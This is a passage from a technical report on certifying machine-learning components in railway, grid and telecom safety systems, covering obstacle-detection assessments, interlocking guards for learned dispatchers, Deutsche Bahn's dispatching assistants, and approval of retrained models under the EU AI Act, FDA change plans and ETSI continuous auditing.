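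- **Synthetic data.** Nobody could show sufficiently that results from generated images carry over to real ones.
- **Corner cases.** The developers would need a way to find the rare, difficult situations in the operating domain before they could test them.
- **Uncertainty.** The design passes on the detectors' confidence when it combines their results, but the partners did not show that this makes the outcome safe.
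- **Data drift.** Methods for noticing changes during operation exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

The gap in synthetic data is a particular problem because the project relied heavily on a virtual test field. Test runs on a working railway are expensive and restricted. Zeller and Schnitzer set aside the concern that the meaning of what the model has to detect could change, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. But people's clothes and vehicles will change, and the system would have to handle that as data drift.

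### The trial assessment

TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD each assessed an example safety case that focused on AI. Missing test data delayed their assessments, which was one reason the partners extended the project by three months. Both companies belonged to the consortium, and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on the requirements for the safety case, so their criticism is more persuasive than their praise. A real approval would need an assessor more independent of the project.

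| Subject | Assessors' judgement |
|---|---|
| Overall method | Suitable in principle, but needs more complete and thorough work |
| Acceptance thresholds | Reasons for choosing them not yet convincing |
| Saliency maps | Too dependent on subjective interpretation |
| Tests | Doubts about whether they were representative and statistically significant |
| Training tools | Suitability not examined |
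| Detection range | Below the required 600 metres |
| Detection performance | Not sufficient for the intended use |

In their summary of the TÜV Rheinland report, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state that the system's detection performance is too poor for it to be used as planned. The report gives no measured detection rate to compare with the 1% target.

Tools matter more for AI because training software, rather than a programmer, produces the learned function. TÜV NORD notes that errors in such tools are harder to discover in the finished product.

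Röhrig also describes a "Section 2½" that the project added to the safety case to cover the uncertain behaviour of learned models. It sits between Section 2 of the EN 50129 technical safety report, which shows that the system works correctly, and Section 3, which covers the effects of faults. The new section mainly deals with dangerous errors that testers have found but developers can't remove, often because they can't make targeted changes to the training without side effects. A programmer can usually correct such an error in conventional software, but with a learned model the assessor may have to decide whether it is rare enough to accept.

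Both companies found that assessing AI relies less on checking against rules and more on individual expert judgement. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and a developer would find it harder to predict what will pass.

### From a detection rate to a hazard rate

Even a good test score would not tell safety engineers how often a train will fail dangerously. Machine learning engineers measure how often a model is wrong on a set of images, and there is no generally accepted method for getting from that error rate to a rate of dangerous failures. Zeller puts this difficulty at the centre of the project, asking "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" about the machine learning results on a slide that compares the two measures.

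Suppose a detector misses the person in 10% of test images. A train approaches someone on the track, and the detector processes ten frames before the last moment at which braking would help. Detecting the person in any one of these frames is enough. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of missing the person in all ten is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}.$$

A mediocre detector thus appears to be almost perfect. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so misses tend to come together. Let $r$ be the probability that a missed frame is followed by another missed frame. The probability of missing the person in all ten frames is then

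$$0.1 \times r^{9}.$$

Now assume that the train runs 5,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss ($r$) | Person missed in all ten frames | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent misses) | 0.00000001% | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1 (one miss means ten misses) | 10% | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |

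Every row has the same score on single images, but the hazard rate in the last row is a billion times that in the first. The detector meets the project's 1% target only if $r$ is below about 0.77, and a test on unrelated images gives no information about $r$.

The SIL depends on which scale is used. In this example, the 1% target allows $2 \times 10^{-6}$ missed obstacles per hour, which would be SIL 1 on the usual hourly scale. The project's SIL 2 comes from a separate scale for functions that a system rarely needs, where 1% is the upper limit of SIL 2.

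Testers can avoid the correlation between frames by counting whole encounters, so that a thousand frames of one volunteer on one afternoon count as a single encounter. By the $3/n$ rule, about 300 independent encounters without a miss would support the 1% target with 95% confidence. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so one train would need more than 300 years of service to collect 300 real encounters. Most of the encounters would therefore have to be staged or simulated.

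The mix of encounters then matters. A detector might miss 15% of people at night and 0.5% by day. If 5% of real encounters happen at night, it misses about 1.2% overall and fails the target. If only 1% of the test encounters are at night, it misses about 0.6% in testing and appears to pass. Röhrig writes more generally that it remains difficult to apply the error rate from limited tests to real operation when nobody is sure how representative the tests are.

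Recall also does not measure false alarms. A system that always reported an obstacle would have perfect recall but would prevent the train from moving. At ten frames a second, a train running 5,000 hours a year processes 180 million frames. One false alarm per million frames would cause up to 180 unnecessary emergency stops a year. Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals. The software could wait for two detections in a row before braking, but it would then miss more real obstacles.

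### Smaller operating domains

Thomas and Conrad suggest narrowing the gap by dividing the operating domain into many smaller ones, an idea they take from earlier research. One such domain might cover a person standing on a left-hand curve at dusk in the rain. Developers would write requirements for each small domain, check that the training data cover it, and test the model separately in it. An assessor could then trace a requirement to particular data and tests, though not to particular weights in the model.

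This would help with the night-time example because a good average could no longer hide a weak result at night. It would also reveal conditions in which misses tend to cluster. But the number of tests grows quickly. Five levels of light, four types of weather and three track layouts make 60 small domains. If each had to meet the 1% target separately, testers would need about 18,000 independent encounters without a miss. A developer could reduce that number by applying the target only to the average across domains, but would then need to know how often each condition occurs on the real line.

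Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to bring a single learned component to basic integrity, or perhaps to the first level of safety integrity. For anything higher, they recommend combining it with other components, such as a conventional checker, a second detector of a different kind, or a comparison with a map. They also suggest that developers state how uncertain each argument in the safety case is, since few of the arguments are simply true or false.

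Their proposals are reasonable, but they do not provide the general method that Zeller found missing. Röhrig expects developers to keep writing a separate safety argument for each application and considers safe.trAIn's procedure too specific to transfer easily to others.

### What is in service

In 2025, Zeller described fully automated trains in open environments as a research topic, with no product available. That September, Röhrig reported knowing of no obstacle detection system that completely took over the driver's task.

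Trials have continued in the German project AutomatedTrain. Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes a plan to equip two regional trains of different series and test how they react to an obstacle on the track, after first testing every software release in a laboratory. Global Railway Review quotes Marc Ludwig of Siemens Mobility saying the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. It also reports that the project has done preparatory work for future approval processes, so approval is still to come.

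As of late 2026, no safety authority appears to have authorised a learned detector to replace the driver on an open main line. Driverless passenger trains still run mainly on metros and similar closed systems. A successful demonstration would provide only a small part of the evidence needed for authorisation. Even if a detector caught all 30 different obstacles staged in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly one in ten, at 95% confidence.

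## Rail interlocking: certifying the guard instead of the learned model

Railways already have a mechanism, the interlocking, that prevents collisions between trains. If a learned model only decides the order of trains and sends its requests through the interlocking, its developers can retrain it without having to show again that trains won't collide. By contrast, if an obstacle detector misses a person on the track, no other equipment is sure to stop the train.

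### How an interlocking works

A route is a stretch of track from one signal to the next with every set of points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) in the right position. When a signaller requests a route for a train, the interlocking checks that the track is clear, that no other train has a conflicting route, and that the points have moved and locked. The signal can turn green only after every check succeeds, and the points stay locked until the train has passed over them.

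Nineteenth-century interlockings used metal bars to block the levers for conflicting routes. Newer ones use relays or software, but engineers can still write down the rules for each station and test them.

Dispatching, not the interlocking, decides which train should go first. It means changing the order, track or destination of trains when the timetable breaks down. Bad dispatching makes trains late, but it shouldn't make them collide.

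### Two trains and one section

The arrangement works for any controller whose dangerous actions engineers can list. Let $s$ be the state of the railway (where the trains are and how the points and signals are set), and let $a$ be the action that the learned model proposes. For each state, engineers work out beforehand the set $A(s)$ of actions that cannot lead to a collision. The guard then carries out

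$$u = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A(s), \\ f(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f(s)$ is a fallback that also belongs to $A(s)$. On a railway the fallback is usually to leave the signal at red.

Suppose trains 1 and 2 approach a single-track section from opposite ends. The model can propose to admit train 1, admit train 2, admit both or hold both.

| State of the section | Safe actions, $A(s)$ | Fallback, $f(s)$ |
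|---|---|---|
| Free | Admit train 1, admit train 2, hold both | Hold both |
| One train inside or cleared to enter | Hold the other train | Hold the other train |
| Unknown, because a sensor has failed | Hold both | Hold both |

At the start, at most one train is in the section or cleared to enter it. No action in $A(s)$ can raise that number above one, so it stays at most one after any number of decisions. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses $a$, so it still holds if the model is retrained or replaced by a program that picks actions at random.

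### What the guard leaves open

Suppose that train 2 is already waiting, train 1 will arrive in two minutes, and each train needs three minutes to cross. The guard permits either train to cross first. A good model admits train 2 at once, so train 1 waits one minute. A badly retrained model holds train 2 for five minutes, until train 1 has crossed.

A faulty third version might propose "admit both" every time. The guard would replace each proposal with "hold both", and neither train would ever move. An operator should therefore count how often the guard intervenes, since a rise after retraining suggests the new model is worse. After several rejections in a row, a simple rule such as first come, first served could take over.

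Trains can also block each other without colliding. Suppose the section leads to a station with only one track, where train 2 is standing. If the guard admits train 1, train 1 will stop at the red signal outside the station, facing train 2, and one of them will have to reverse. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) studies such deadlocks in its simulation project *Spurplan-4*, including those that follow AI dispatching decisions. Engineers could remove deadlocks from $A(s)$ too, but the guard would then have to look several moves ahead, which would make it more complicated and harder to verify.

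Delays can also be dangerous. Passengers on a stranded train sometimes climb out and walk along the track, and the collision proof does not cover that danger.

### Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistants

The interlocking does not protect punctuality, so evidence that a learned dispatcher performs well has to come from simulation and live operation. Deutsche Bahn (DB) uses two dispatching assistants, which rely on learning to very different degrees.

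The first, KI Dispo, uses reinforcement learning to support dispatchers of the S-Bahn, the suburban rail networks of large German cities. It grew out of a prototype for Stuttgart, which Thiele, Carl and colleagues describe in *Wie kann die KI helfen, bessere Dispositionsentscheidungen zu treffen?* (2020). They ruled out training a model to copy past decisions because DB had too few records of them, and because the timetable or the infrastructure changed every year. Instead, an agent learned in a simulator that started from real past situations. The agent's state was a list of ones and zeros showing which stretches of track were occupied, and its actions changed the order in which trains entered the busy central line. Its reward was the average speed of all trains.

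In the test, trains approached a junction from two directions, with twice as many from one as from the other. Thiele and colleagues report that the agent clearly outperformed a first-come, first-served rule. But a reward based on average speed gives an almost empty train the same weight as a full one, so the agent could score well while making more passengers late.

By mid-2023 the S-Bahn networks in Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich were using the tool. Pitane Blue (2023) reported that DB was also testing it between Elmshorn and Sylt, where freight, local and long-distance trains share the line. Deine Bahn's *Die Verkehrswende gemeinsam beschleunigen* (2023) put the expected saving for 2023 at about 90,000 minutes of delay, with Berlin due to join. That is about 247 minutes a day. Even if all the savings were in Stuttgart, which ran 838 trains on a weekday, the average gain would be about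 18 seconds a train. Most of the benefit would probably come on disrupted days. The total also depends on an estimate of how late the trains would have been without the tool.

The second assistant, ADA-PMB, belongs to DB InfraGO, the company that runs the tracks. It uses mathematical optimisation to search for the plan with the least total delay across all trains in an area. According to Richta (2025), who leads the team, machine learning only provides hints that speed up the search. One model supplies a likely speed profile for each train, which improves performance by up to about 10%. DB also tested a model that predicts whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant gain and isn't in use. A bad hint could slow the search and leave a worse plan when time runs out (the target is under 60 seconds in mixed traffic), but the plan would still have to satisfy the optimiser's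 constraints.

A train dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation. A signaller then checks that each accepted recommendation is safe and carries it out through the interlocking. On stretches between Munich and Lindau that no dispatcher supervises, signallers have received recommendations directly since 2025. This removes one human check but leaves the interlocking in place.

Around Frankfurt, dispatchers followed 7,183 recommendations about the order of merging trains and did not follow 3,048. When they followed the advice, trains gained about 100 seconds on average relative to their schedules, though the effect varied widely between locations. This was not a randomised trial, and dispatchers may have rejected the advice mainly in difficult situations, where trains would have lost time anyway.

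### How DB put them into service

DB introduced ADA-PMB gradually. *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit* (Richta, 2023) describes laboratory validation from 2016, with data from the Offenburg–Basel line, and a first live trial in October 2020 on part of the Berlin S-Bahn, where all trains run at similar speeds. Use in mixed traffic followed two years later. The system now covers four regions with dense traffic, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, and it remains advisory.

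*KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) lists intensive test phases and monthly visits to control centres for KI Dispo. The dispatcher "retains full authority to act", and a simulation shows the effect of a suggestion up to an hour ahead.

Neither presentation mentions a safety certificate for the algorithms. This is consistent with the rail rules, because DB could reasonably argue that a new source of advice is not a significant change under Regulation 402/2013 as long as the signaller's duties and the interlocking stay the same. Approval would then be largely an operational decision about whether the advice is useful.

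More automation would make safety depend more on the interlocking. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, DB's digitalisation programme, tested reinforcement learning for traffic management, and it significantly outperformed conventional optimisation in six of seven scenarios. Computing time stayed at around 10 to 20 seconds as the number of trains rose from 20 to 35. The programme's later research, *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025), uses several learning agents to produce detailed schedules for both planning and live dispatching. If such a system requested routes itself, the interlocking would have to catch every dangerous request without help from a signaller.

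### When the guarantee holds

The proof for two trains applies to the real railway only if its model of the railway is correct. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about verification in general, where trust in a system's safety comes largely from trust in the model. The example above assumes that trains stop at red signals, but a real interlocking may also have to keep some track clear beyond a signal in case a train slides past it. If workers add a siding and nobody updates the rules, the guard may admit two trains to the same track. Engineers therefore need to recheck the collision proof after changing the track layout, but not after retraining the dispatcher.

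Software that verifies interlockings can have faults too. A model checker searches the possible states of a system for one that breaks a requirement. If it finds one, engineers can examine it, but if it finds none, it normally gives no further evidence for that result. Seisenberger and colleagues cite several cases of bugs in such tools. They propose that the tool also produce a certificate, to be checked by a much simpler program that has been formally proved correct. This is feasible for an interlocking because its requirements are precise.

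The guard also needs reliable sensors. Many railways detect trains with a track circuit, a small current in the rails that the train's wheels short-circuit. A broken wire or a power cut looks the same as a train, so the signal turns red. Rust or crushed leaves can cause the opposite error by insulating the wheels from the rails, which makes an occupied section look free. Even a guard with correct rules could then let a second train into that section.

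A safe action must also be available in time. Turning a signal red doesn't help if a train that needs 600 metres to stop is only 300 metres away. Interlockings therefore keep a route locked for an approaching train until the train has passed or has had time to stop, even if the signaller cancels the route. A learned dispatcher that changes its plan late can't give the track to another train before then.

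Finally, the guard must be impossible to bypass. When equipment fails, German signallers can use a substitute signal to send a train past a red signal. In February 2016 a signaller did this by mistake near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, and two trains collided head-on, killing 12 people. If a signaller followed a learned system's advice under such a procedure, the collision proof would not apply.

### From Simplex to ISO/IEC TR 5469

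The general design comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Simplex was partly meant to let engineers upgrade control software while the system was running, which is much the same problem as retraining.

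The international guidance on this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It classifies AI partly by how close it is to a safety function. At Usage Level D, the AI is not part of the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have sufficiently separated the two. Existing safety methods are then enough, even if nobody knows how to verify that type of model, and the model may learn online. At every other level, the model may learn only offline, during development.

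There is a good argument for classifying an AI dispatcher that works through an interlocking as Level C, which covers AI that affects a safety function indirectly, even though it looks like a Level D system. The report's example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A poor dispatching model could make trains meet many more red signals, which would give drivers more chances to pass one by mistake and make the equipment that stops them act more often. The collision argument would still hold after retraining only if it allowed for that higher demand. Developers could set a limit on unplanned stops at red signals and test each new version of the model against it.

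According to the same document, simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it imitates the limiter, which makes the learning pointless. Interlockings largely avoid this problem because the same trains can usually run safely in several different orders.

TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will include requirements in Part 1. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* includes in its scope the use of a conventional safety function to keep a system with AI safe, as an interlocking does. Part 3, which will contain examples, was at the committee draft stage when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

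### Weaker guards in power and radio

Power grids have protection relays, which measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Like an interlocking, a relay works whatever the controller does. But it protects a piece of equipment, not the supply of electricity. Suppose three identical lines share 240 MW, each with a limit of 100 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 120 MW each. If a relay then disconnects the second line, the third carries all 240 MW and is disconnected too. The customers lose power even though every relay worked correctly. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a major line because heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit, and the cascade that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

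A guard against blackouts could check each action against the N-1 standard, but $A(s)$ would then depend on a much larger model than the rules for a station. $A(s)$ may also be empty, because a railway can stop all its trains and remain safe for a while, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout the guard is supposed to prevent.

In mobile networks, an operator can easily limit individual settings, such as an antenna's tilt or transmission power, but acceptable settings can combine badly. Two neighbouring antennas might each be allowed to tilt down by up to 10 degrees, but if both do so, people halfway between them may lose their signal and be unable to make an emergency call. Whether this happens depends on the terrain, the buildings, other cells and where people are, so no short list of rules defines a safe state in the way that "one train per section" does on a railway. Returning to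 the previous settings is usually tolerable, but the operator often discovers only after service has declined that it needs to do so. A retrained antenna controller therefore still needs new tests of coverage and emergency calls, even if it stays within its limits.

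## What happens to an approval when the model is retrained

Most learned controllers have no safeguard as strong as a railway interlocking, and their approval is based on evidence about one version of the model. To deal with later versions, lawmakers and standards bodies can require approval of each one, approve a set of changes in advance, or approve a method of checking that runs continuously.

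A hypothetical controller helps to compare them. It regulates the voltage on a regional grid by adjusting transformers and inverters. On the first of every month its provider retrains it on the latest two years of measurements, keeping the same design, inputs and available actions. In the seventh month the provider also adds a new input, a forecast of electric car charging. It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act would class such a controller as high-risk, but we assume here that it would.

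### Approving every version

If an authority approves each version separately, the evidence always matches the model in service, but approval delays each update. If an assessment takes two months, the January version of the voltage controller enters service in March, when two newer versions are already awaiting approval. Meanwhile the grid runs on a model fitted to older data, so a slow approval can reduce safety when conditions are changing quickly. Reviewers of North American remedial action schemes and testers of 5G phones would face the same backlog.

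European rail law reduces the backlog by requiring an independent assessment only for significant changes. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company decides whether a change is significant by considering how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. It must also consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. This criterion suits monthly retraining well, because twelve small changes can add up to a large one.

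Suppose each new version of the voltage controller is allowed to cause at most 5% more voltage violations than the version it replaces. After twelve updates that each meet this limit, violations could be 80% higher ($1.05^{12} \approx 1.80$). The simplest remedy is to compare each version with the one originally approved as well as with its predecessor.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

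The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The wording fits online learning best, but a provider that periodically replaces one frozen model with another can rely on the general definition, which already excludes planned changes.

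*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports this reading. It concludes that a routine update covered by a change plan declared in advance would probably not be a substantial modification, as long as the changes stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. Without that condition, a provider could exempt almost any change by mentioning it in the plan. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, but on this point the analysis stays close to the Act's text.

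Retraining without a plan is harder to classify. CERRE gives the example of a hiring tool that its users periodically retrain on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. The voltage controller could similarly become more accurate in the city and less accurate on long rural lines. The Act doesn't specify how large such a shift must be before it affects compliance.

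The EU's Blue Guide, which explains product law in general, offers a rough test. A modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. The guide also allows the manufacturer to skip tests on anything the modification didn't affect. This saves a lot of work when an engineer replaces one part of a machine, but less when a neural network is retrained, because retraining may affect any of its decisions.

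A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. If a utility buys a voltage controller and retrains it on its own measurements in a way the vendor didn't plan for, the utility may have to carry out a new assessment. The vendor can prevent this by including local retraining in the original plan, but it then has to show in advance that such retraining is safe.

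The European Commission hasn't settled these questions. Its May 2026 draft guidelines cover only classification, leaving requirements and obligations to later documents. In June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and it does not appear to have published them since. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, covers the assessment of modified systems in its own guide, but a national guide can't settle these questions for the whole EU.

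The closest model may be the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. The European Commission has issued practical guidance on the act, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. CERRE describes draft guidance with examples of software updates, each assessed for whether it enables new attacks or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. CERRE recommends similar lists of examples for the AI Act, with numerical thresholds where feasible. For the voltage controller, a useful threshold would limit how much worse any one part of the grid may become.

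### Plans approved in advance

The rules for telecommunications, power and rail contain no detailed format for approving changes in advance. The most developed format comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises predetermined change control plans for devices. Like network operators, medical software makers want to keep improving a model after a regulator has examined it.

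Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, provided that it follows the plan. The plan has three parts, which would look something like this for the voltage controller:

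| Part of the plan | What it contains | Voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Monthly retraining on the latest two years of data, with the same design, inputs and actions |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test against criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update | 3,000 simulated days without a voltage violation, then a trial on one substation with the old version ready to return |
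| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | Steadier voltage might require more transformer adjustments and wear the equipment out sooner |

The manufacturer can't use the plan to install an update that fails the agreed tests or to give the device a new intended use. A plan may include automatic updates and ones that differ between hospitals.

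An early example is Caption Guidance, which uses AI to guide medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan in February 2020, before Congress had passed the law on such plans. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had an authorised plan. This is probably partly because many of the devices were older than the guidance, and partly because a manufacturer has to predict how it will improve its device. A plan that covers only retraining doesn't help if the engineers later want to use a different kind of neural network.

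Two differences limit what a grid regulator could copy. First, a manufacturer can often test diagnostic software on stored scans with known diagnoses, because the software's answer doesn't change the scan. The voltage controller changes the voltages it will measure next, so its protocol would depend heavily on a simulator. Second, FDA reviewers can reject a plan that is too vague, whereas under the AI Act the provider of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance, so it would judge whether its plan was good enough.

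### Continuous auditing

In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), a specification for continuous checking. ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. The method starts with a list of the laws and standards that apply to a system. The provider turns each requirement into a risk, a metric, a threshold and an automatic measurement, then records them in a form that software can execute. Stakeholders review this record.

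An assessment then runs every time the provider deploys a new model, and at fixed intervals in between. Events such as significant drift or a security anomaly can also trigger one. If the measurements meet their thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status; otherwise, the status must be adjusted or revoked. The provider can run the scheme itself or give an outside assessor access to the evidence. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's computers could renew or revoke as data arrive.

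The specification works through the case of a fictional company that forecasts demand for an online shop. Its software compares recent sales data with the training data every day, using the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the training data in category $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of recent data. The index is zero if the shares are identical. The company set a limit of 0.20, and when the index reached 0.27 its system became temporarily "non-conformant", with eight days to retrain the model.

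The voltage controller could use the same index. Suppose solar panels pushed power back towards the substation in 10% of the hours in the training data, and now do so in 30%. Then

$$\text{PSI} = 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + (-0.2)\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.27,$$

which would also exceed the limit. This is useful as an early warning, because the index rises as soon as the inputs change, even if no voltage has yet left its permitted range. But it can't show whether the controller is coping well with the new conditions. It could also stay low while the controller got worse, for example if customers' equipment began to respond differently to the same voltage.

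An eight-day deadline is reasonable for a shop, where the risk in the meantime is ordering too many shoes, but it is too long for a grid to go without a safe controller. Revoking a certificate doesn't switch the controller off, so the utility would need to make a loss of conformity trigger a fallback, such as conventional voltage control.

Continuous auditing is much better at detecting drift than at measuring rare failures. By the $3/n$ rule, a month without a serious failure rules out only rates above about one every ten days, and the count restarts at the next retraining.

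The provider also has considerable freedom to choose what counts as passing. In another of the specification's examples, a company accepts personal data in up to 0.5% of its outputs and log entries because its own engineers documented that level as tolerable. ETSI requires providers to justify thresholds by the intended use, and an outside assessor may verify them. But if only the provider assesses a voltage controller, it could pass every check because the provider set a lenient limit.

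The specification is one way to meet the AI Act's requirements, and the Act does not make it compulsory.

### The voltage controller under each approach

| Event | Approve every version | Approve changes in advance | Check continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Full assessment | Full assessment, including the plan | Approval of the checking method, then a first automatic assessment |
| Monthly retraining | New assessment every month | No new assessment if the update follows the plan and passes its tests | Automatic assessment at every deployment, with no new approval of the method |
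| New input in month seven | New assessment | New assessment, unless the plan named this input and explained how to test it | Automatic assessment, and new approval of the method if the change is significant |

The AI Act mostly matches the middle column. The monthly retraining needs no new assessment if the provider planned and documented it. Adding the charging forecast as an input doesn't change the controller's purpose, but it could affect compliance because the forecast might be wrong, arrive late or come from an attacker, and the original tests didn't cover any of these cases. The new input would therefore probably be a substantial modification unless the provider had planned for it.

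A far-sighted provider could have listed the forecast in the initial assessment and promised to test the controller with missing and falsified values. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but avoids later assessments. Its value still depends on its tests, and a test written before an input exists may miss ways that input can fail.

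The continuous approach also lacks a clear boundary between changes that need a new approval and changes that don't. ETSI requires a new approval of the method after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements, but gives no numerical test of significance. Adding the charging forecast as an input would very likely count as significant, because none of the existing metrics measures the forecast's quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, acknowledges the same problem in its field, where there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification.

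None of the approaches deals well with effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the scores more accurate, but the other two systems were validated with the old scores and may now perform worse. Similarly, a retrained voltage controller on a grid might hold voltages slightly lower and give a learned overload detector readings unlike any in its training data. ETSI's method lets one system's audit import the conformity status of another supplier's component. That status would show that the voltage controller had passed its own tests, as the updated scoring system had in the hospital example, but the utility would also have to test the detector with the new controller's outputs.

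### Twelve chances to pass a bad update

Every approach relies on tests, and any test will sometimes pass a model it should reject. Suppose the test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time. If the provider submits twelve bad updates in a year and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{12} \approx 0.46.$$

A test that looks strict for one update thus has a nearly even chance of passing at least one bad update over a year. The chance is the same if the provider submits a single bad update twelve times and each submission gets a new independent test. A rule that limits resubmissions is therefore almost as important as the test.

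Twelve bad updates in a row would be unusual. If one update in ten is bad, the chance that a bad one passes during the year falls to about 6%. But a regulator doesn't know that proportion, and has reason to plan for a provider whose training process has a fault that affects every version.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If the simulator leaves out a kind of fault, every version that mishandles that fault can pass. In the extreme case where all twelve tests succeed or fail together, the chance that a bad update passes during the year is only 5%, but if one passes, all twelve do.

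One remedy is to set the error rate for the whole year. To keep the chance of passing any of twelve bad updates at 5%, each test may wrongly pass only about 0.43% of them. Suppose that a bad controller causes a voltage violation on one simulated day in 1,000, that a good one does so on one in 20,000, and that an update passes only if it gets through the test with no violation at all:

| | 5% error for each update | 5% error for the whole year |
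|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing one bad update | 5% | 0.43% |
| Simulated days in each test | About 3,000 | About 5,460 |
| Good updates wrongly rejected | 14% | 24% |

The extra simulation takes little compute, but the test rejects more good updates. Each rejection leaves an older model in service for another month, which can be harmful during drift. A test that allowed a few violations over a much longer run would separate good controllers from bad ones more reliably.

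Even under a strict annual limit, the chance of a wrong approval adds up over many years. A regulator could cap the total chance at 5% over the system's life and use half of what remains each year, which gives 2.5% in the first year, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The tests would gradually become longer as the annual limit shrank. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied similar policies for medical software in 2021. In their simulations, simple approval rules that did not control the error rate regularly let a model deteriorate step by step. Rules that controlled it limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

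### When the test set wears out

The arithmetic becomes less reliable if the provider uses the same test set every month. Engineers keep the changes that raised the score and drop the others, so the model gradually adapts to the test even if nobody trains it on the test data.

Suppose engineers prepare 20 versions of the controller, each of which truly handles 95% of difficult situations. On a test of 1,000 situations, chance moves a score up or down by about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3% on average, so the engineers would see a 1.3-point improvement that doesn't exist. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it accumulates as the engineers repeat the selection each month.

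The cleanest remedy is to use new test data for every update. This is easy for normal operation, because a grid produces new measurements every month, but hard for rare faults, where the data has to come from a simulator or a small historical collection. An outside assessor could keep the fault cases secret and report only whether the update passed. Engineers would then have much less to adapt to than with a detailed score, but also less help in finding out what went wrong.

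In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a more elaborate solution, the reusable holdout. The developer can query the test set only through software. If the test result is close to the training result, the software returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. The developer learns when a model has overfitted but little about individual test cases, so the set remains useful for many more queries, though not indefinitely.

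A fixed test set has the advantage that scores from different months are comparable. The voltage controller's provider could therefore keep a sealed set of faults for comparing new versions with the original, and use fresh measurements to check that the model suits current conditions. If a new version does better on the fresh measurements but worse on the old faults, somebody has to decide whether those faults can still happen.

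### The dispute over online learning

A model that learns online keeps changing without a new version to submit, so the evidence soon no longer matches the model in service. The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues leaves such models out, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows them only where they can't affect a safety function.

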